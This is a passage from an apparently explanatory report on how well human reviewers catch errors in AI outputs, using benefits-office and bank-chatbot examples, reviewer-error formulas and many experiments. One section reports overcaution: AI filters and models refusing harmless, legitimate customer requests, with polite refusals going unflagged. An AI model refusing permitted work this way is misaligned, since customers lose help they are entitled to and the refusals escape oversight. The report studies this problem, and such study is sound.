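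Accuracy figures are harder to interpret when experts disagree on the correct labels. If two experts agree on 87% of cases, a filter that copied one of them would score 87% against the other. The three experts who labelled Dou and colleagues' test cases initially agreed on 86.9% of them. After discussion, they changed 108 labels and discarded 30 cases they could not settle. The published F1 scores therefore exclude some of the hardest cases, which a bank's reviewers would still have to decide.

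*Bielik Guard* (2026), a set of filters for Polish text, preserves disagreement among labelers by training on the percentage of people who put a text in a category. Tests count the text as a violation if at least 60% did. The developers do not report agreement among labelers, because they reject the assumption that each text has one correct label. A bank could use the same method to identify contested answers, but it would still have to decide whether to send them.

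### Refusing legitimate requests

With the middle threshold, the bank would block 9,990 legitimate answers to stop 950 violations. Some customers would rephrase the question, but others would give up. The FCA estimated from a 2022 survey that 4.2 million UK adults had at least £10,000, held mostly or entirely in cash, and were willing to take some investment risk. It believes some firms hold back help because they interpret the rules too cautiously, and that customers may suffer as a result.

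A refusal can come from a filter or from the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the two separately for Claude Opus 5, using harmless requests chosen to be difficult. The provider's filter blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would therefore have left most of these refusals in place.

The model's own refusals are also harder for the bank to notice. Reviewers can overturn a filter's decision when they reach it in the queue, but a polite refusal by the model breaks no rule and isn't flagged for review. The bank can find these refusals by regularly asking its chatbot questions it should answer. Gehrmann and colleagues had experts write 649 ordinary business questions to measure false alarms, and the bank could use a similar set to test the whole system.

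The bank can also reduce the harm from each false alarm. Instead of just refusing to answer, the chatbot could give general information about bonds and offer an appointment with a qualified adviser. The bank could then use a lower threshold, as long as it had enough advisers to keep the appointments.

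## When review should reduce errors, in theory

A caseworker who reviews drafts can miss a wrong draft or object to a correct one. If she changes a correct decision, she adds an error, so review can leave an office with more errors than it started with.

### Errors removed and errors added

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* her false-correction rate. The wrong decisions that remain after review are the errors she missed and the correct drafts she spoiled:

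error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, so *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The benefits office's model gets 4% of its 10,000 drafts wrong. If caseworkers have a detection rate (*d*) of 60% and a false-correction rate (*f*) of 1%, they correct 240 of the 400 wrong drafts, miss 160 and introduce errors into 96 correct ones. Errors fall from 400 to 256. The ratio *d*/*f* is 60, well above the 24 required for review to reduce errors.

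Now suppose the provider improves the model until it gets only 1% wrong, and caseworkers who rarely see an error start to catch only 30% of them. They miss 70 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoil 99 of the 9,900 correct ones, so review raises errors from 100 to 169. Even if they caught 60%, there would be 139 errors. As long as caseworkers spoil 1% of correct drafts, they would have to catch more than 99% of the wrong ones for review to reduce errors.

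The same arithmetic applies when the reviewer is another AI model. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that having a model review its own answers gave the highest detection rate but did not improve final accuracy. In one set-up, accepting all 18 mistaken objections would have made accuracy lower than with no review.

The detection rate counts corrections, so it leaves out errors that a reviewer notices but doesn't correct. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings in those cases, slightly more than the 17% they revised when the system was right.

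### When some errors do more harm

The formula counts all errors equally. We can account for differences in harm by multiplying the right-hand side of the condition by the average harm of an error the reviewer adds, divided by the average harm of one she removes. With the improved model, caseworkers remove 30 errors and add 99, so review still reduces total harm if the errors they remove are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones they add. That could be true if they mostly catch wrong refusals that would leave someone unable to pay the rent, and mostly add small overpayments.

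Conversely, a reviewer's overall rates could satisfy the original condition even though she does more harm than good. For example, a caseworker might reliably correct payments that are a few dollars out but occasionally turn a correct grant into a refusal.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The fall in the detection rate from 60% to 30% is invented, but psychologists have measured similar declines in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

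Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

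Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the cause determines how the false-correction rate changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Demanding stronger evidence also reduces false alarms. In the standard model of such decisions, if a caseworker's detection rate fell from 60% to 30% for this reason, her false-correction rate would fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

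Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation for the prevalence effect. They had 60 people look for a T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If a distracted caseworker signs half her letters unread, she will catch about half as many errors and wrongly flag about half as many correct letters.

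For the improved model, which makes 100 errors, these explanations lead to different results:

| Why the detection rate falls to 30% | False-correction rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers find fewer errors but spoil as many correct drafts | 1% | 70 | 99 | 169 |
| Caseworkers sign half the letters unread | 0.5% | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Caseworkers demand stronger evidence | 0.1% | 70 | 9 | 79 |

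Review therefore still helps if caseworkers have become more cautious, but not if they have stopped paying attention. An office that measures only the detection rate can't tell which has happened.

The laboratory results may overstate the problem for caseworkers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many people who missed rare targets had seen them but answered too quickly, and that they caught the mistake when allowed to correct their last response. A caseworker can usually take back a letter before it goes out. Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger effect when people learned after each attempt whether they were right, and caseworkers seldom get that feedback.

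Without such feedback, people sorting objects into categories have sometimes broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. A caseworker who did this would start objecting to the kinds of drafts she used to accept, and her false-correction rate would rise.

Attention can also change from one case to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing an AI agent fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect.

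### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour.

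This limit doesn't apply directly to the benefits office. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A draft letter also stays on the screen until the caseworker signs it. But making her sign doesn't ensure that she reads the letter. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, and that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

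A company typically automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task" if the company had brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate. She thought the operator could judge only whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable. A caseworker checking a model's decision on a claim is better placed to catch errors if she can phone the claimant or examine a document the model did not use.

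Bainbridge also warned that skills fade without practice. The first people to monitor an automated plant had learned by running it manually, but their successors would not have that experience. Caseworkers who have decided thousands of claims themselves may catch errors that new recruits miss, so the detection rate could fall over the years even if the model never changed. Bainbridge suggested that operators spend part of each shift controlling the plant by hand, or practise on a simulator. She thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice.

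She advised against creating extra failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. A benefits office takes a similar risk if it adds too many drafts with known errors to the queue to measure how often reviewers catch them.

### When two checks miss the same errors

If one check misses too many errors, an office can add another. The share of errors that gets past both is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors.

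Psychologists have studied whether a second look catches what the first missed by showing people the same display twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing twice should be the product of the two miss rates, as *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) explains. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched displays for one or two letters. When a display contained one faint target and one clear one, people missed a target on both viewings of 17.8% of displays, compared with 4.8% when both targets were clear. A second look is therefore good at catching lapses, such as a payslip line that a caseworker skipped, but less useful for an error that is hard to see or a legal exception that she has never learned.

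Different checkers may miss different errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. In the benefits office, a second AI model could catch many of the first one's errors but still overlook a missing document.

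Litvak did not measure false alarms, which can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose one caseworker reads each of the original model's drafts, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-correction rate of 1%. This leaves 256 errors. Adding a second caseworker who has the same rates and reads independently makes almost no difference. If one objection is enough to change a draft, the two caseworkers miss 64 errors and add 191, for a total of 255. If both have to object, they miss 256 errors and add 1, for a total of 257.

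A third caseworker could decide the roughly 380 drafts on which the first two disagree. If she has the same rates and judges independently, the total falls to about 144. This estimate is optimistic because people tend to disagree about the harder cases.

### What checking costs and who pays

At three minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 500 hours. In the original example, they reduce the number of errors by 144, so each error avoided takes about three and a half hours of work. If the improved model makes 100 errors and cautious caseworkers reduce them to 79, each error avoided takes about 24 hours.

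*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when review is worth its cost. Let *q* be the probability that an output is correct, *r* the probability that it is wrong after review, *c* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile if:

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

For the benefits office, *q* is 96%, *r* is 2.56% and *c* is three minutes. Review is worthwhile if an error does more harm than the loss of about 208 minutes of staff time. A wrong refusal that leads to an appeal hearing probably does, but a misspelt street name does not. If the office used a single confidence threshold for every part of a letter, reviewers would therefore check some parts too often and others too rarely.

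Three minutes may also be the wrong amount of time. In the opinion article *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh observes that people usually know when they have finished writing something, but not when they have checked enough. A checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

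*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns. If finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is 1 − exp(−*t*/5). A reviewer would find 45% of errors in three minutes, 70% in six and 91% in twelve.

In Lijo's example, an error that gets through takes 600 minutes to deal with later, while one found during checking takes ten minutes to repair. Checking then saves time overall only if the model's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%). This is nearly eight minutes per draft for a model that is wrong 4% of the time, and less than one minute for a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

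A reviewer who follows this rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts with either model. A better model saves her time, but claimants receive just as many wrong letters until the model's error rate falls below 0.85% and she stops checking. Lijo assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct drafts, which leaves out one of the main reasons for reviewing less.

Lijo's calculation includes all 600 minutes, regardless of who loses them. If the caseworker herself loses only 60 of them when she misses an error, because the claimant and the appeals staff lose the rest, her own threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. With a model that is wrong 4% of the time, she loses less of her own time on average by signing without checking. A target for letters per hour strengthens this incentive, because each objection takes her time and mostly benefits other people. Even when she checks, she usually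 finds nothing wrong, and Feigh suggests that this can feel unproductive.

Misplaced trust has a similar effect. In Lijo's example, a caseworker thinks the model is wrong 2% of the time when the true rate is 4%. As a result, she spends three and a half minutes less on each letter than she should and lets through twice as many errors, though a manager who measures only speed would see an improvement.

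### Splitting the cases

An office could let the model decide some claims alone and give others to a caseworker to decide from scratch, instead of having a person review every claim. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) explains a method called learning to defer, in which software learns when the model should decide and when to pass the case to a human expert.

Suppose 8,000 of the month's claims are routine and 2,000 are unusual, with these numbers of errors:

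| | Routine claims | Unusual claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Caseworkers decide everything | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| Model decides routine claims, caseworkers decide unusual ones | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The split produces fewer errors than either would alone, and fewer than the 256 left by reviewing every draft. But the 2,000 unusual claims take an hour each, and those 2,000 hours are four times as long as the reviews take.

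Learning to defer takes into account both the model's and the person's chances of being right, whereas abstaining when unsure depends only on the model's. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a difficult claim and a caseworker has a 60% chance, the model should decide it. To train such a system, developers need records of human decisions on similar claims, along with the correct answers.

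Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) write in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* that these methods usually assume people will go on deciding as they did before. Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt this when she argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. For example, a caseworker who sees only unusual claims may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like.

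An office could also use software to choose which cases people check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In the main scenario, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and people correct 80% of those, which fixes 64% of detectable errors. Some versions also send unflagged cases for ordinary review. These versions are slightly more vulnerable to failed corrections than to missed flags, because a flagged case gets no second review.

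In Europe, the 8,000 decisions that nobody reviews would also be solely automated, so the GDPR's restrictions on such decisions could apply.

### When a person and a model together beat both

Splitting gives each case to one decision-maker. A caseworker who considers both the draft and her own evidence might do better, if she knows something that the model does not. Amin and colleagues give a medical example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

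If the doctor and the system relied on the same scan and always made the same mistakes, the second flag would add no information and the chance would still be 6.5%. A doctor who treated the flags as independent would believe it was 83.1%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, the gain from AI assistance equals the value of the new information it provides minus the loss from using that information badly.

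Whether AI assistance improves a person's decisions depends largely on how much of the AI's evidence she already has. With little overlap, assistance helps even if she ignores the correlation between her evidence and the AI's. With moderate overlap, a weak model makes such a person's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, it is better for either the person or the model to decide alone. If models keep improving while people's use of them does not, the model alone eventually does best at any level of overlap.

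Knowing how confident the reviewer and the model each are does not settle whose answer to use when they disagree. Suppose a caseworker is 95% sure of her answer on each of 1,000 claims and is right on 950 of them. The model agrees with her on 940. If all 50 of her mistakes are among the 60 claims on which they disagree, she is right on only ten of those 60. Her 95% confidence is accurate across all 1,000 claims but far too high for the 60 on which somebody has to choose between her answer and the model's.

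Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules for combining well-calibrated probabilities from a person and a model in yes-or-no decisions, such as averaging them or following the more confident one. They prove that any such rule does worse than both the person and the model in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The theorem does not show how common such situations are, and an office may never encounter one.

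One safe exception is to let either the reviewer or the AI decide and have the other override only when certain. A caseworker could override a draft that gives an income of $18,400 when the payslip shows $1,840. For less obvious errors, Peng and colleagues conclude that a guaranteed advantage requires either independent judgements or data on how often the reviewer and the AI are each right when they disagree. An office could collect such data by having caseworkers decide a sample of claims before they see the drafts, then establishing the correct answers.

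### What these models leave out

Most of these calculations use a single detection rate, but caseworkers differ in skill, and the same caseworker may catch nearly every wrong date and hardly any misapplied exceptions. The calculations also assume that every claim has a correct answer, but two experienced officials may reasonably disagree about whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job.

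The models also treat each decision separately. Gaube and colleagues point out that longer-term oversight can lead developers to retrain or redesign the system. If caseworkers correct 240 drafts in a month and 60 of those drafts misread the same employer's payslips, the developers can fix the fault and lower the error rate in every later month, but the formula counts only the 240 corrections.

It also treats the model's error rate as fixed, but the promise of review may affect which model an agency is willing to use, as Green argued. Suppose the benefits office would have waited for a model that is wrong 2% of the time, but instead accepts one that is wrong 4% of the time because caseworkers will check it. It then sends out 256 wrong letters a month after review, compared with 200 from the better model without review.

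## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

The benefits office does not know its caseworkers' detection rate, because nobody has a list of the wrong drafts they signed. In experiments, researchers know which outputs are wrong because they plant the errors themselves. They show people outputs that supposedly come from an AI system, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones people correct.

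### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a BI-RADS category, which indicates how suspicious the image looks. They also saw a suggested category for each mammogram. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten correct to build the radiologists' trust in the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

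| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the detection rate, since a radiologist who rated a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion had corrected an error. Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. The gap between the middle and last columns overstates how much wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone, because the middle column includes the help from correct suggestions.

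Another experiment in Sánchez's review tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the system failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The true size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had few readers and its cases were chosen to include many system errors.

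Advice from language models may be harder to resist because it is fluent and confident. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no direct test of it. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. Half got the model's own suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not prevent the effect. The course may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

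### A system that gets worse

A model that has worked well may fail after a software fault or a change in its data. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. As a further clue, the picture of the sound wave shown with each of the last ten came from a different recording.

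The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the system's answer, which gave the researchers a measure of unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings cannot explain the decline. From the second block onwards, participants did worse with the system than without it.

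Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, although its error rate had risen from 10% to 100%. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

The participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors who disagreed with the system to doubt themselves.

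### Checking figures against a table

Many reviewers do something closer to clerical work, comparing an output with a document. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and marked the statement above each one, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The rules for deciding appeared on the same screen.

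The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, to test whether first impressions lasted. Whether those three were correct made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven, four of which were wrong.

People caught some types of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of miscopied numbers, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of errors where the figure was in the right place in the table but broke one of the written rules. To recognise one of the correct figures as correct, people had to know about two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% accepted it.

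In the benefits office, a miscopied number would be an extra digit in a claimant's income, and a broken rule would be a payment that the model counted as income although the regulations exclude it. A caseworker should be better at catching broken rules than an online worker who has just read three screens of instructions, because she knows the regulations much better. The experiment still suggests that an office should separately measure how well reviewers catch each kind of error.

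If the four wrong figures included one of each kind of error, the detection rate was about 67%. The overall accuracy, also about 67%, then implies that people rejected roughly 10% of the correct figures, excluding the one that most of them got wrong. At these rates, the benefits office's caseworkers would correct 268 of the 400 wrong drafts each month but introduce errors into 960 correct ones, so the number of wrong drafts would rise from 400 to 1,092. This is too pessimistic as a forecast because people object less often when errors are rare.

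### Teachers and wrong marks

None of these experiments shows whether people defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that the source of a wrong mark can matter, depending on whether the mark is too harsh or too lenient. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10, which they said came from either a colleague or an algorithm. A list told the teachers which answers were correct. Four were correct in the harsh version, so the fair mark was 8, and only one was correct in the lenient version, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers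 then gave their own mark.

When the original mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if the original was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an algorithm's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the algorithm label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too lenient, the average distance was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the algorithm label, and the difference was not significant.

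The label therefore accounts for only a small part of the problem. The original mark was three points off, and the teachers left about half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had given the mark and the list showed the right answer. Most of what looks like automation bias here may be anchoring, a reluctance to move far from a number already given.

Teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology deferred more to the algorithm's harsh marks. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support choosing an office's most technically confident staff as reviewers.

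Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers what they thought of whoever had given the mark. Their analysis suggests that teachers left harsh marks unchanged when they saw the algorithm as competent. Because the teachers answered these questions after marking, they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

The harsh version is more worrying for the benefits office. If caseworkers treat a strict draft as a sign of a competent model, they will catch fewer wrong refusals than wrong grants, and wrong refusals do more harm.

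### People who rely too little on AI

Other experiments have found the opposite fault. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's estimated probability for each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model did not use. Since many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

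The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have improved by copying it. When they saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect includes both gains and losses. Seeing the prediction improved radiologists' assessments when the model gave a condition a very low probability, but worsened them when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

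Doctors can be wary of AI even when they know how accurate it is. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. Some doctors read that the result came from an AI prediction and others that it came from a dipstick test, with the same stated accuracy. Those who thought it came from AI changed their estimates 41% less than the others, and about a third of doctors largely ignored the AI.

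Too little reliance on a model may also explain why better models do not always lead to better decisions. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed its good suggestions or asked it the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

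*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In that analysis, people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. Combinations lost accuracy on decisions but gained on tasks such as writing. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

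Comparing a person using a model with the better of the person alone and the model alone sets a demanding standard. A caseworker could be more accurate with the model than without it and still fail this standard because the model alone was more accurate. An office needs this comparison to decide whether to keep the reviewer, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether to buy the model.

### How both faults can occur together

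The two sets of results are compatible, because a reviewer can accept too many wrong outputs and also reject too many right ones. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 claims. A caseworker signs 80 of the 90 correct drafts and wrongly changes the other ten. She also signs six of the ten wrong drafts and corrects the other four. She has relied on the model too much six times and too little ten times, and the office ends up with 84 correct decisions instead of the 90 it would have had without her review. Telling her to trust the model less would probably raise both her detection rate and her false-correction rate, so she would benefit more from being able to tell which drafts are likely to be wrong.

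In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants were less accurate than the system, so they must have rejected some of its correct answers. In the last block, they accepted about four in ten of its wrong answers.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the radiologists' results with a formula for how people revise a belief. In simplified form, it is:

odds after seeing the AI = odds before × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

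The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if not. Someone who uses independent evidence correctly has a *b* of 1. The researchers estimated the radiologists' *b* at about 0.26.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a condition, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's evidence has a strength of 8. If this evidence is independent of what she has already seen, the odds should rise to 2, a probability of 67%. With a *b* of 0.26, she gives the AI too little weight, and the odds rise only to about 0.43, a probability of 30%.

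Suppose the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow on the X-ray that she has already taken into account. It adds no new information, so she should stay at 20%. But Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, so she goes to 30% again. This time, the same change gives the AI's prediction too much weight. This is a form of correlation neglect, which Huang and colleagues also found among the Danish doctors.

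### Remedies that researchers have tested

If the AI's answer anchors people, they might do better by committing to their own answer first. Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment did this, and it did not improve their accuracy overall. In the last block, where the system was always wrong, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The groups had only 24 people each, so the method may not actually do harm, but participants who judged first often gave up their answer when the system disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues think that judging first might still help doctors keep their skills.

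Explanations of how a model reached its answer might help a reviewer spot mistakes in its reasoning. Sánchez doubts explanations that software generates after the model has made its prediction, because they only approximate what the model did and two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A persuasive explanation may also make people trust an output more without helping them judge whether it is correct. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

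Sánchez prefers sources that a reader can check and a clear statement of the model's uncertainty. For a refusal letter, the sources might be links to the payslip and the regulation. The X-ray experiment is a reason for caution about showing uncertainty, though, because seeing the model's uncertain probabilities made the radiologists' decisions worse.

**Warnings.** In Skitka's flight simulator, students followed an automated aid's bad instructions although they knew it could fail. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made members of the public take on less of an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. It found no sign that it mattered whether the AI's errors were false alarms or missed cases. Warnings may therefore help without being enough, and their effect may fade over time.

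**Payment.** Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. Participants may have already been trying hard, or may have thought the prize too small or too unlikely. In the X-ray experiment, some radiologists could earn a $120 bonus, and their chance of getting it rose with their accuracy. The bonus had no significant effect on how they used the AI.

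Both schemes rewarded accuracy in general, so they don't show what would happen if an employer paid for each error found. Such a scheme would need a penalty for wrong objections, because otherwise a caseworker could earn more by rejecting everything. The experiments also tested only extra rewards, not whether removing a target for letters per hour would help.

**Making objections easier.** Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. As the researchers had expected, this group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for other factors. If missing errors matters more than rejecting correct figures, the researchers suggest having one group flag errors and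 another correct them. In the benefits office, a caseworker who disagreed with a draft could then pass it on with one click, as quickly as signing it.

**Choosing sceptical reviewers.** About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But four of the seven figures were wrong, so suspicion helped more than it would in most offices. If a model is right 96% of the time, equally suspicious reviewers could add more errors than they remove.

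### Dividing the cases

An organisation can also stop asking people to review the cases where they add least. For the X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who did.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, went further and used new participants to test a policy for splitting cases. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the internet. For each statement, GPT-4o supplied a probability that it was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of another $20.

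In the first stage, 1,501 people checked 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. People did better than the AI where it was undecided, scoring 62% when the AI could do no better than 50%, but they did worse than the AI where it was confident. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was undecided.

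From these results the researchers worked out the best policy. The AI should decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest. They then compared five policies with about 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Its probability | 72.3% |
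| People decide everything | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Nothing | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Its probability | 74.9% |

The best policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people review everything with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Nearly all of the benefit came from deciding whether a person or the AI should handle each case. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others added almost nothing.

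Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers let the AI influence them too little, but apparently for a different reason. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that the fact-checkers gave the AI about the right weight but were too confident in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. If overconfidence is the cause, telling people how accurate the AI is may do little, and showing them their own record might do more, but the experiment did not test this.

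The best way to divide cases between people and AI changes as models improve. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though much smaller than before, but its gain over letting the AI decide everything had become negligible.

### Checking a model that knows more than the reviewer

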